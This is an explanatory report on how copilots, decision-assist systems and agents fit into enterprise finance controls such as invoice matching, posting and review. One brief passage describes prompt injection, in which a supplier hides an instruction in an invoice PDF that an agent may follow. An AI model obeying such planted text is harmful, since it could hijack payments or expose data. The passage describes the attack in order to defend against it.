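# Copilots, decision-assist systems and agents in enterprise software: where control and review sit in each

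## The three classes of AI and the business controls they enter

Organisations use enterprise software to record what they buy and sell, what they owe, whom they pay and what they have promised their customers. Since 2023 the main vendors, including SAP, Oracle, Microsoft and Salesforce, have built generative AI into these programs. Some AI features draft text for an employee. Others score records, for example by marking an invoice as a possible duplicate. A newer group carries out several steps of a process and changes the records directly. Anyone responsible for the accuracy of those records needs to know which kind of feature is in use, because the last point at which an error can be stopped is different for each.

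### What the software records

An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system combines a company's operating and financial records, including purchase orders, stock, deliveries, supplier invoices, payments and the general ledger (the full set of accounts behind the financial statements). These records share data, so when a warehouse worker records a delivery, the accounts department sees the change. A customer relationship management (CRM) system holds contacts, sales in progress, quotations, complaints and messages between staff and customers. A finance platform handles one part of accounting, such as supplier invoices, expense claims or the month-end close (completing and checking a month's accounts), and usually passes its results to an ERP system.

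In this fictional example, a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month, or about 500 each working day. Reading every invoice in full, at three minutes each, would take 500 hours a month, roughly the working time of three people. One invoice is for 50 office chairs, which a buyer ordered at $120 each. The warehouse has recorded that all 50 arrived. The invoice then goes through six steps.

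1. Receipt: the supplier emails a PDF. The software reads the supplier's name, the invoice number, the quantity, the price and the total, and opens a record. The supplier has charged $122 a chair, so the total is $6,100.
2. Matching: the software compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, a test that accountants call three-way matching. The quantities agree. The price is 1.7% above the order, and the company tolerates up to 2%, so the invoice passes.
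3. Approval: the manager whose budget bears the cost accepts it.
4. Posting: an entry in the ledger raises the furniture account by $6,100 and raises the company's debt to its suppliers by the same amount. From here on the invoice affects the financial statements.
5. Payment: on the due date the company instructs its bank to send $6,100. A second entry clears the debt and reduces cash.
6. Reconciliation: at the end of the month an accountant compares the ledger's cash account with the bank statement and looks into any differences.

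Microsoft's product documentation page *Three-way matching policies* illustrates the matching step with two employees. A worker in the receiving department records five machines on a product receipt. The accounts payable coordinator then checks that the supplier's invoice bills for the quantity received and that its prices are within tolerance.

A commit is the moment an output takes effect. The chair invoice has two commits, the posting and the release of the payment. Sending the supplier an email about the price would be another. The company can correct a wrong posting with a second entry, but to undo a wrong payment it may need the cooperation of whoever received the money. Every step before a commit, and some steps after it, can serve as a control point, where someone or something can prevent an error, or catch and correct it.

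### The controls around the invoice

Internal control is a process, carried out by an organisation's board, managers and staff, that aims to give reasonable assurance that the organisation will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. This standard definition comes from *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, which the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) published in 1992 and revised in 2013. COSO, formed in 1985, is a voluntary private-sector body with no regulatory power. Its sponsors are five professional associations, including the American Institute of CPAs and the Institute of Internal Auditors. The Center for Audit Quality, a policy body for US public company auditors, quotes the definition in its introductory *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019).

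A "reasonable" standard allows for some errors. US securities law sets it at what would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs, and they can legitimately consider cost. In the chair example, the company pays $100 more than agreed, but its controls work as intended. It chose a 2% tolerance because investigating every small difference across 10,000 invoices would cost more than the differences themselves.

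Controls are preventive or detective. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, defines both in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting. A preventive control is meant to stop an error or fraud from occurring, such as by matching the chair invoice before payment. A detective control is meant to find an error or fraud that has already occurred, such as by comparing the cash account with the bank statement. The same check can be either, depending on when it is done. A search for duplicate invoices can prevent a loss if it is done before the payment run, but a search through last month's payments can only find one. The GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which US federal agencies follow, emphasizes preventive controls. The case for this emphasis grows stronger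 as processing speeds up, because a company that relies on a month-end reconciliation can repeat the same wrong payment for weeks before anyone looks.

Segregation of duties is the rule that no single actor may both carry out a transaction and approve or conceal it. According to the Center for Audit Quality, the rule helps because two people are less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone, and less likely to make the same mistake. In the chair company, the employee who enters a supplier's bank details may not release payments to that supplier, because one person could then invent a supplier and pay it. The employee who releases payments may not reconcile the bank account, because they could then hide a false payment that the reconciliation would reveal.

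Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is the set of internal control processes that give a company reasonable assurance that its financial statements are reliable. Suppose a company receives chairs on 30 December but doesn't post the invoice until January. It loses no money, but its year-end accounts understate what it owes. A year-end search for deliveries without invoices is an ICFR control that would catch the omission. A buyer's check that $120 is a good price for a chair falls outside ICFR, because the statements would be equally accurate at a bad price. The distinction matters legally in the United States, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of most public companies to assess ICFR every year.

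General IT controls govern the software that the other controls run on. The PCAOB lists controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations. The matching step depends on its 2% tolerance, which is ineffective if any clerk can raise it to 20%. A general IT control limits who may change the tolerance, requires someone else to approve the change and keeps a record of it.

In February 2026 COSO published guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images or code and underlies most copilots and agents. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) keeps the five components and 17 principles of COSO's existing framework and explains what they require of the technology. Two of its points apply directly to the invoice. Generative AI is probabilistic and can give wrong answers that sound certain, so COSO advises companies to treat its outputs as claims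 that need validation. Prompts, thresholds and the connections through which a model retrieves documents also now need the same rigour as other controlled system settings. Rewording an agent's instructions may change which invoices it pays, much as editing the tolerance does.

### One invoice, three classes of AI

A copilot is an AI feature that drafts, summarises or answers for a person, who decides whether to use the output. For example, an accounts clerk sees that the chairs cost $2 more than the price on the order and asks the copilot to query the difference. The copilot takes the order number and the two prices from the ERP system and drafts a short email to the supplier. The draft may be wrong, perhaps because it cites an older order at a different price, but nothing has left the company yet. The person who accepts the draft commits it, here by pressing "send".

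A decision-assist system is an AI feature that scores, ranks or flags records so that people or rules can decide what to do with them. Suppose a supplier sends a $6,100 invoice, and the ledger already holds one for the same amount, dated three days earlier, with a number that differs only by a hyphen. A test for identical invoice numbers would miss the pair. The decision-assist system also compares supplier, amount, date and order number, and gives the new invoice a score of 0.91 as a likely duplicate. The company sends invoices that score 0.80 or higher to a person, so an employee compares the two and decides whether to approve the new one. If the score had been 0.70, the company's rule would have let the invoice continue towards payment without anyone checking whether it was a duplicate.

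An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and changes records or sends messages through software tools. An agent assigned to clear the day's invoices might read the PDF of a $6,100 invoice, look up the order and the delivery, find the price within tolerance, pick a ledger account, post the invoice and schedule the payment for the due date. If it picks the account for office supplies instead of furniture, the ledger is wrong as soon as the agent posts the invoice, and possibly no employee has seen it. The agent commits changes itself, within the permissions and limits the company has set, except where the run stops for a person's approval. Scheduling a payment is less consequential than releasing it, so a company can let an agent post invoices and schedule payments while a treasurer still releases each day's payments to the bank.

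Ordinary automation belongs to none of these classes. ERP systems could match invoices by fixed rules long before generative AI, and software robots that copy figures from one screen to another also follow fixed instructions. COSO excludes both from its guidance because they do only what someone explicitly programmed them to do. An agent may call the same invoice-matching function, but it also works out which function to call next and what to do when the result is unexpected. COSO's own scheme is finer, with eight capability types ranging from extracting data to working with people in a chat window.

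The differences grow with volume. A clerk who sends 200 queries a month can read all 200 drafts. An agent that misreads one supplier's new invoice layout may repeat the mistake on every invoice from that supplier until somebody notices. The COSO guidance therefore calls for controls that keep small errors from spreading through a process.

### From assistants to agents, 2023 to 2026

The first generative features in these products were copilots. In March 2023 Microsoft announced Dynamics 365 Copilot for its ERP and CRM applications, and Salesforce announced Einstein GPT for its CRM applications. Both could draft sales emails and replies to customers for an employee to edit. SAP announced Joule, a conversational assistant for its applications, that September. Agents followed about a year later. Salesforce announced Agentforce, a product for building and running agents, in September 2024 and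 made it generally available in October. Microsoft announced a first set of agents for Dynamics 365 that same month.

Microsoft then announced the public preview of five ERP agents in *A new era in business processes*, an undated post that cites a 2025 report. One of them, the Account Reconciliation Agent, matches ledger entries, flags discrepancies and recommends ways to resolve them. As evidence that it works, Microsoft reports that one customer, the manufacturer Lifetime Products, saw immediate improvements, but the post gives no figures.

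Oracle (2025) announced a Payables Agent that October and described it as handling most of the chair invoice's path. The agent is meant to take in invoices from email, portals and PDFs, extract the data, match it to orders and receipts, create the accounting entries, apply tax, policy and fraud checks, and route the invoice for approval and payment. Oracle called its new agents "planned" and said it might change their features, timing and price.

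SAP named its programme Autonomous Enterprise at its Sapphire conference in the second quarter of 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Autonomy domine* (2026), the programme comprises more than 50 assistants, which direct over 200 specialised agents. In 2023, "assistant" meant software that answered an employee's questions, but SAP now uses the word for software that coordinates agents through a whole process. SAP (2026) says in the conference's news guide that the Financial Closing Assistant automates postings and reconciliations, which makes it an agent under the definitions above.

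Much of what the vendors announced was not yet generally available. Software usually goes through a preview or early-adopter stage first, when selected or willing customers try it and the vendor may still change it. Once it reaches general availability, any customer with the right licence can run it. The table gives the status each vendor stated at the time of its announcement.

| Vendor | Feature | Work it does | Status at announcement |
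|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, October 2025 | Payables Agent | Takes an invoice from arrival to routing for approval and payment | Planned, no date |
| Microsoft, undated | Account Reconciliation Agent | Matches ledger entries and flags discrepancies | Public preview |
| SAP, second quarter of 2026 | Joule agents in SAP Ariba Buying | Guide purchasing and enforce buying policy | Generally available |
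| SAP, second quarter of 2026 | Invoicing Assistant | Takes on accounts payable work | General availability planned for June 2026 |
| SAP, second quarter of 2026 | Receiving Assistant | Creates goods receipts | General availability planned for September 2026 |
| SAP, second quarter of 2026 | Governance Assistant | Coordinates controls and automates their testing | General availability planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 |

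A planned date shows only what the vendor intends, so anyone designing controls for one of these features should check what is switched on in the company's own system, and in which release. SAP planned to make its invoicing assistant generally available some months before the assistant that coordinates and tests controls. A company that adopted each on its planned date would run the invoicing assistant with its existing control tools during those months.

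Demand is also uncertain. In Constellation Research's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026), the analyst Holger Mueller called SAP's vision a compelling start, though not a unique one, and left open whether it offered enough value. According to the same article, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Microsoft and Workday all hope to become the place where customers direct their agents. A company that buys from several of them may therefore have agents from different vendors working on the same invoice.

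### How many firms run agents

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large survey, suggests that agents are spreading quickly in big companies, though less so in finance. It surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Chatbots, which mostly work as copilots, were further along, with 47% of all respondents reporting that they were being scaled across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents.

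The figures for single functions are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade report on the same survey, says 12% of respondents are scaling agents in IT, the highest share for any function. Most CRM work takes place in service operations, where the share is 9%, and in marketing and sales, where it is 8%. Strategy and corporate finance is at 5%, the same as supply chain management. The survey has no separate category for accounts payable, so 5% is only a rough guide to how many companies use agents on supplier invoices.

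All of these numbers depend on respondents' reports about their own employers and on how they understood the word "agent". Tinkoff and colleagues defined agents as systems based on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several workflow steps autonomously. Vendors use the word more loosely. Microsoft's Expense Agent, for example, reads receipts and suggests how to classify them. A respondent whose colleagues use it could reasonably answer that the company runs agents, even if an employee still checks and submits every claim.

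## Deciding which class a feature belongs to

Product names are a poor guide to class. Releasebot's *Dynamics 365 Finance Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's page, describes a feature called Copilot that reads suppliers' emails, updates delivery dates on purchase orders once the buyer approves, and then notifies the planners who depend on those orders. That feature is an agent by the definitions used here. Oracle labels its Access Certification Advisor an AI agent, but it only recommends whether an employee should keep or lose a software role, and a person decides. A company that relied on these labels would put too few controls on the first feature and probably the wrong ones on the second.

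### Five questions to ask in order

The unit to classify is a single route from an input to a commit rather than a whole product, because one product may contain several routes with different people at the end of them. Five questions determine the class of each route.

1. What does the output change? It may change only what a person reads, such as a draft. It may add a score, a flag or a recommendation to a record. Or it may alter the record itself, move money or send a message.
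2. Who commits it: a person, a fixed rule that acts on a score, or the AI system?
3. How many steps run between one human act and the next?
4. Can the company reverse the effect, and would it need anyone else's help?
5. Does the system read text that outsiders wrote, such as supplier emails or invoice PDFs?

The first three answers determine the class. A feature is a copilot if it produces a draft for a person to commit, a decision-assist system if it produces a score or recommendation for a person or a fixed rule to act on, and an agent if it makes changes itself over several steps. A feature with an approval gate is still an agent if one approval sets off several changes. For example, the Dynamics feature waits for the buyer to approve, then updates the orders and messages the planners without further approval.

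The last two answers show how strict the controls need to be within the class. An agent that posts ledger entries poses less risk than one that sends emails, because nobody can unsend an email. Outsiders' text matters because a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form. In an attack known as prompt injection, a supplier could hide a sentence in a PDF that the model then follows as an instruction. COSO warns that such inputs can expose data or hijack a process. If a copilot drafts something odd after reading an invoice with a hidden instruction, a person may notice, but an agent may already have acted on it.

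Suppose a supplier of the fictional invoice company emails to say that it has changed banks. A feature reads the email, finds the supplier's record, compares the sender with earlier correspondence and replaces the account number. The feature is an agent because it takes several steps and then changes a record that determines where money goes, without any human action. The company can quickly restore the old number, but it would need a bank's help to recover a payment already sent to the new one. The email that started the run came from an outsider, possibly a fraudster.

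Now suppose the company changes the feature so that it only flags the request, and an employee phones the supplier on a known number and types in the new account. The feature has become a decision-assist system, although the model and product name are the same.

### The theory behind the classes

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. For the chair invoice, acquiring information means reading the PDF and fetching the order, and analysing it means finding that the price is 1.7% too high. Choosing an action means deciding whether to post, hold or query the invoice, and carrying it out means making the ledger entry.

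An agent performs all four functions. A decision-assist system does most of the work of acquiring and analysing information and may recommend a choice, but a person or a rule determines the final one. A copilot fits the model less neatly because, after gathering and analysing information, it prepares the material for an action, such as a finished email, before anyone has chosen to take that action.

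The model also has a ten-level scale for how much of the choosing and acting the machine does. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it decides everything without input from the person. Levels five and six are the useful ones for question 2. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level six, the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. The two can look alike on a screen. An invoice feature that posts after 24 hours unless someone objects appears to include an approval, but if the clerk is on holiday the invoice posts anyway. The company should therefore classify it as a feature where the system commits the invoice.

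Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who used to read invoices now judges flags, which takes a different skill. But their four functions don't cover question 5. Much of this research concerned aircraft and air traffic control, where the inputs are mostly instrument readings, whereas an invoice feature reads text from people who may gain from manipulating it.

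The more recent *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes finer distinctions among agents, defining five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and gives advice when it asks. An approver steps in only for blockers or for actions specified in advance, and an observer watches and can stop the run. For example, a treasurer who must release each payment is an approver. One who reads the previous day's payment log is an observer, and can find a wrong payment only after it has gone out.

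### Eight features classified

The table applies the questions to features from three vendors and one Microsoft partner, HSO. Its sources include Sage Intacct's *Use Subledger Reconciliation Assistant* and Microsoft's *Reinventing business process with AI*, which describes the HSO product. The evidence varies in quality because some entries come from help pages, which explain what each button does, while Oracle's come from a product page written to attract buyers.

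| Feature | Vendor's label | What the output changes | Who commits | Outsiders' text? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot for Finance in Outlook | Copilot | Helps draft emails to customers about unpaid bills | User | Probably, customers' emails | Copilot |
| Oracle Variance narrative generation | Generative AI | Drafts text about differences in performance figures | User | No | Copilot |
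| Sage Intacct Subledger Reconciliation Assistant | Appears in the Copilot panel | Alerts the user to a difference between ledgers | User | No | Decision-assist |
| Oracle IPM insights | Neither generative nor agent | Flags anomalies and biases in planning data | User | No | Decision-assist |
| Oracle Access Certification Advisor | Agent | Recommends keeping or removing a user's access | User | No | Decision-assist |
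| Microsoft Account Reconciliation Agent | Agent | Adds a recommended fix to a ledger exception | User | No | Decision-assist |
| Oracle Cash Processing Agent | Agent | Creates receipts from bank statement lines and matches payment advice to them | System | Yes, customers' payment advice | Agent |
| HSO PayFlow Agent | Agent | Answers suppliers' emails about payments | System | Yes, suppliers' emails | Agent |

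Two of the four features labelled as agents are decision-assist systems. Some features can't be classified from their descriptions, which are too vague. Oracle says its Ledger Agent can "autocreate adjustment journals", which could mean that the entries post automatically or that they wait for an accountant. The feature is an agent only if they post automatically; otherwise it prepares a correction for someone else to commit. A buyer should ask Oracle which it does and then try the feature in a test system.

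Microsoft and others give conflicting descriptions of the company's Account Reconciliation Agent. A subledger holds the detail behind a ledger total, such as the amount owed to each supplier, and the two should agree. Microsoft's *Account reconciliation* describes a workspace that lists each disagreement as an exception, for which the agent recommends an action. If the amounts on a transaction do not match, the agent might recommend a new journal entry. The user can accept that recommendation, reverse the transaction, link it to another one, or accept the difference unchanged.

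The agent does run several steps without help. Microsoft's *Set up and configure the Account Reconciliation Agent (production ready preview)* describes giving it its own user account and security roles, and using a sample script to turn on 16 automated flows, including "Determine work to be done" and "Log recommended action". None of the flow names mentions posting. The names alone are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the rest of the documentation, in which each run ends with a suggestion.

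Even here, accepting a suggestion does not correct the ledger. Choosing "Create journal entry" opens the journal, where the user still has to make and post the entry. According to Microsoft, the item moves to the list of addressed exceptions even if the user posts nothing, and selecting "Undo" returns it to the open list. The workspace shows a green "Fully reconciled" status once every exception is addressed, so that status could conceal a difference that nobody has corrected. If the user posted an entry before selecting "Undo", the ledger may also need a reversing entry.

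Other accounts make the feature sound more independent. A Microsoft product page says the feature matches and clears transactions "autonomously", but a Microsoft release plan describes automatic resolution as a "longer-term vision". ERP Today's *Dynamics 365 Wave 1 Puts Agentic AI at the Heart of ERP* places the feature among agents that "act rather than advise", but also says it flags exceptions for human review.

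The newest description comes from AlfaPeople, a company that sells Microsoft services. According to its *Month-End Closing in Minutes with the Account Reconciliation Agent* (2026), an update due for general availability from September lets the agent classify exceptions itself, without creating a task for the accountant, and lets users approve or reject matches in batches. Based on its documented behaviour, the feature is a decision-assist system. If a customer's release clears some exceptions without human action, the feature acts as an agent for those exceptions. The customer can find out whether this happens only by testing that release.

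### When a setting changes the class

Many features have a setting that determines whether a person sees the result before it takes effect. COSO gives the example of a reconciliation agent that posts automatically only when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and the item breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a queue for human review.

Suppose the fictional company has a feature that reads an invoice, matches it to the order, picks a ledger account and recommends the posting. A clerk accepts or rejects each recommendation, so the feature is a decision-assist system. The company then switches on automatic posting for confidence scores of 0.95 or higher. Of the 10,000 monthly invoices, 6,000 reach that score, and the feature posts them without a clerk's review. It is an agent for those 6,000 and still a decision-assist system for the other 4,000.

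A simpler feature can stay in its class even when it acts automatically. If the duplicate detector scores an invoice and a fixed rule blocks anything above 0.95, the feature is still a decision-assist system because the score triggers one predetermined action. However, no clerk checks the rule's decisions for mistakes. Settings can also give people back some control. Microsoft's *Preview automatic bank reconciliation matching results* describes a feature that lets users preview automatic matches and handle exceptions during matching.

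COSO names "threshold creep" as a risk of automated posting. In the fictional company, the month-end queue is long, so a manager lowers the threshold to 0.90 and 7,500 invoices post unseen. Two months later someone lowers it to 0.85 and the number reaches 8,500. Each change looks small, and nobody decides that 85% of invoices should bypass the clerks. COSO recommends requiring several people to approve any change to the threshold, keeping evidence of it and sampling the postings afterwards. The company must also choose the threshold from measured errors, since a model's confidence of 0.95 may not mean it is right 95% of the time. Because lowering the threshold moves invoices into the agent class, the change needs the same evidence as any other change of class.

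A feature can change class in practice without any change to its settings. If staff always follow a score, the score determines the decision. COSO's definition of reliance helps identify when this has happened. In its example of reliance, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting using only the AI's output. In the contrasting example, the control owner repeats the matching for all the items or a sample. Both processes include human approval, but only the second includes a check whose result could differ from the AI's.

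A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that staff have stopped thinking, because the scores may be accurate. The company needs an independent check. Suppose the detector flags 400 invoices as duplicates and the clerks reject 399 of them. Another employee then examines all 400 without seeing the scores and finds that 360 are true duplicates, a precision of 90%. The clerks must have rejected at least 39 of the 40 genuine invoices. The company should then treat the detector as the decision-maker, even if the process chart assigns the decision to the clerks. The EU Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

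Written reasons are weaker evidence than they may seem. Oracle's Access Certification Advisor lets a reviewer accept its recommendation and generate a detailed comment supporting the decision, which Oracle presents as a way to strengthen audit evidence. The comment might do that if the reviewer has checked the facts. Otherwise, the file contains a human approval and a plausible reason that both came from the same software.

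### Other ways to divide the field

COSO sorts generative AI by capability, partly because product names change too quickly to build controls on. Its eight capability types are listed in the order data moves through them, from arrival to decision. The last column below is not from COSO and shows where each type usually falls in the three-class scheme.

| COSO capability type | COSO's example, shortened | Usual class |
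|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Takes details from customer support emails | Feeds any class |
| Data transformation and integration | Applies standard product categories across online shops | Feeds any class |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matches supplier invoices to purchase orders | Decision-assist or agent |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up and compiles a package for review | Agent |
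| Judgment, forecasting, and insight generation | Predicts customer demand | Copilot or decision-assist |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Looks for equipment failures in sensor data | Decision-assist |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Condenses new privacy rules for a compliance officer | Copilot |
| Human–AI collaboration | Writes code that a programmer reviews | Copilot |

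The first two types expose a gap in the three-class scheme, which focuses on the commit and largely leaves out errors that enter earlier. In one of COSO's examples, a procurement team uses generative AI to extract discount terms from contracts. A supplier adopts a new template with unusual phrasing, and the tool reads it as "no discount". The wrong term could then reach a copilot's email, a decision-assist score or an agent's payment. A reviewer of any of these would need to open the contract to find the mistake. COSO's controls for this type include extra review of new templates before the data is passed on.

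One weakness of COSO's types is that a feature can keep its type when a company removes human approval, the change that matters most for control. An invoice-matching feature, for example, belongs to the third type whether a clerk approves every posting or the company has turned on automatic posting.

KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) distinguishes a single agent from an agentic workflow. In its example, a single agent performs a three-way match. In a workflow, an orchestrator agent delegates the match, the research into any discrepancy and the messages to the supplier to specialised agents, then sends the resolved issue for final approval. The three-class scheme could class both as agents, or class the single agent as decision-assist if it only reports its match. KPMG's distinction draws attention to the risks of a workflow. One agent may accept another's wrong output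 because its task doesn't include checking it. The workflow may also combine roles the company used to keep separate, and if all the agents use the same model, one flaw can affect every step, including the steps meant to check the others.

SAP classifies its software by how it reaches a result. According to Computer Weekly, a skill performs one repetitive operation with fixed inputs and outputs and no reasoning, such as retrieving a stock level. An agent handles problems that take several steps and require reasoning, and assistants direct the agents. These classes help a tester, who can check a skill against expected answers but must try an agent on many unusual cases. They are less useful for determining who is in control. SAP's example agent predicts stock shortages and *suggests* how to reorder, which makes it a decision-assist system if a buyer places the order.

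Microsoft sorts agents by who builds them: Microsoft itself, a partner or the customer. That determines who can explain a change in behaviour and who has to test it. Microsoft says custom agents can create journal entries in an ERP system, so a customer who builds one takes on much of the testing that a vendor would otherwise do.

The best argument for using three classes is that a feature's class determines which controls a company examines. For a copilot, the company looks at how people review drafts. For a decision-assist system, it looks at the threshold and the queue, and for an agent, at permissions, limits, approvals and reversals. An accounts manager can answer the first three questions without knowing how the model works, and the answers stay the same if the product is renamed.

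The classes are coarse. The scheme puts an agent that schedules a meeting in the same class as one that pays suppliers, and KPMG's single agent in the same class as its full workflow if both make changes. It also misses extraction errors, and a feature can belong to two classes on the same day. These are good reasons to record more than the class, but not to replace it, because none of the other divisions shows as directly where the last check before a commit sits.

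COSO recommends an inventory that lists each use of AI with its capability type, owner, purpose, data sources, model and importance. A company can add the class, the threshold and the answers to the last two questions. For invoice posting, the fictional company would add: "Agent at 0.95 or higher, decision-assist below; reversible by a second entry until payment; reads PDFs from suppliers."

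## Reviewing what a copilot drafts

A copilot's draft has no effect until a person accepts it, so that person's check is the main control. Access rights limit what can get into the draft, and links to the source records make the draft easier to check. At the fictional invoice company, the chairs were billed at $122 each but listed at $120 on the order, and the clerk's query about them goes through five steps.

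1. Question: the clerk opens the invoice and asks the copilot to query the price. The software adds standing instructions that the vendor or the company wrote, for example on tone and on subjects to avoid.
2. Retrieval: the copilot searches the company's records and passes the relevant ones to the language model. Here it finds the purchase order, the delivery record and two earlier emails. It should search with the clerk's own access rights, so that an order the clerk may not open never reaches the model.
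3. Draft: the model produces a short email that gives both prices, with a link to each document.
4. Edit: the clerk opens the links, compares the figures and changes the wording.
5. Commit: the clerk presses "send".

An error can enter a draft before the clerk sees it. Suppose the buyer agreed to a new price of $122 in March, but the amendment is in a folder that the copilot doesn't search. The draft email is then wrong even though every figure in it matches its source. The clerk could catch the error by asking the buyer whether the order had changed, but not by checking the links.

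### Who may see the records, and who may see the draft

A copilot can search everything an employee can open, so an employee with too much access no longer needs to know that a file exists to see what it contains. Suppose the fictional company keeps a payroll spreadsheet on a drive that the whole finance department can read. A clerk asks for a summary of warehouse costs, and the answer lists three colleagues' salaries. The copilot followed the access rules, but the rules were too broad. The company should narrow its permissions before it switches the copilot on, and limit the search to folders that have a responsible owner. COSO recommends role-based access to the sources a model retrieves from.

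Even with correct access rights, information can still reach the wrong recipient. COSO gives two examples, neither about a named company. In "The Over-Helpful Copilot", an assistant suggested customer emails that occasionally included internal jargon and nonpublic details of the product roadmap. The company added filters, required human review before users shared drafts externally, and began monitoring outputs for patterns of sensitive content. In the other case, a communications team used an assistant to draft quarterly shareholder letters, and one draft included unpublished financial forecasts. The team reconfigured the assistant to block any unpublished financial figure unless the investor relations team had validated it.

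The employees in these cases may have been allowed to read the roadmap or the forecasts. Retrieval checks the permissions of the person who asks, not those of the person who receives the email. A filter that blocks unpublished figures works even when the reviewer is tired, so it is the better control for information that a company can list in advance. It is less useful for a stray remark about next year's product, which may contain no figure or keyword to match, so the reviewer still has to check for such remarks.

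### What to look for in four kinds of draft

**Customer email.** The reviewer compares names, order numbers, prices and dates with the records, and checks every recipient. Promises need the most care. If a customer complains about a late delivery and the draft offers a 10% discount and a replacement by Friday, the reviewer has to find out whether anyone authorised the discount and whether the warehouse can meet the date. Finally, as in the roadmap case, the reviewer checks whether the recipient is allowed to know everything in the message.

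**Variance commentary** explains why actual results differ from the budget. Suppose a company spent $42,000 on furniture against a budget of $30,000, and the draft attributes the overspend to higher supplier prices. The $12,000 difference is correct, but paying $2 more for each of 50 chairs explains only $100 of it. Most of the rest comes from desks the company had planned to buy next quarter. A reviewer who only recalculates the total would approve a false explanation. To catch the error, a reviewer can put an amount on each stated cause and see whether the amounts add up to the difference.

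**Contract summary.** Omissions are the main danger, because a summary links only to the clauses it includes. The reviewer should start from a list of the terms that matter, such as renewal, termination, price changes and liability, and look for each one in the contract and its amendments. In another of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team used a tool to find clauses that let a party end a supplier contract without giving a reason. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much worse on scanned faxes. The company began sending low-confidence faxes for manual review and required reviewers to confirm the tool's extractions before anyone based a legal decision on them.

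**Proposed journal entry.** Accounting software usually rejects an entry whose debits and credits don't balance, so the errors that reach a reviewer tend to be in balanced entries that use the wrong account or month, or repeat a cost already posted. The reviewer compares the amount and delivery date with the supporting documents, looks for an earlier entry for the same cost, and checks whether the account fits what the company bought. The clerk who asked the copilot for the entry is its preparer, so under segregation of duties another employee should approve it.

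Reviews should be documented in more detail when the stakes are higher. COSO wants companies to record prompts, inputs, outputs, source references, and the model version and settings, but describes the aim as "traceability, not paperwork". For the chair email, an automatic log of the request, the draft, the sent version, the user and the time is probably enough. For a journal entry, the file should also list the documents the reviewer opened, any changes they made and why, and who approved the result. COSO also recommends recording contrary information when reviewers disagree with an output. Keeping both the draft and the final version lets the company count how often people change drafts, although a reviewer may leave a draft unchanged because it was good or because they didn't read it.

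### How many errors reviewers catch

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered the question said they check generative AI's output at least some of the time. The paper also notes that little research exists on how people check such output in ordinary use. An employer needs to know how many errors this checking finds, which a survey can't measure.

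The closest test of a copilot comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and planted errors in four of the drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the wrong drafts on average. At least 13 physicians missed each one, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The task resembles answering a customer, in that a professional reads a message, edits a suggested reply and sends it. The sample was small, and the physicians may have taken less care than usual because the patients were not real. But more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, and reviewers may check less carefully if only one draft in 25 is wrong.

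Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is one likely cause of review errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides the resulting errors into two kinds: following incorrect advice, and missing a problem that the software did not flag. A reviewer can easily make the second kind of error when a contract summary leaves out a clause.

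Other studies found better results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tissue samples were above or below a 25% threshold, with AI advice. Across 560 assessments, the advice led them to reverse their initial judgment 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right, the 7% doesn't measure how often the experts accepted wrong advice. Time pressure didn't change how often they abandoned right answers, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

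*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites an even better result, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks out of place, which probably makes it easier to find than a false statement in a fluent email. The paper also warns that omissions are particularly hard to identify, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

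The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. A copilot creates similar extra work when users can accept a draft in one click but must go through four menus to open the source document.

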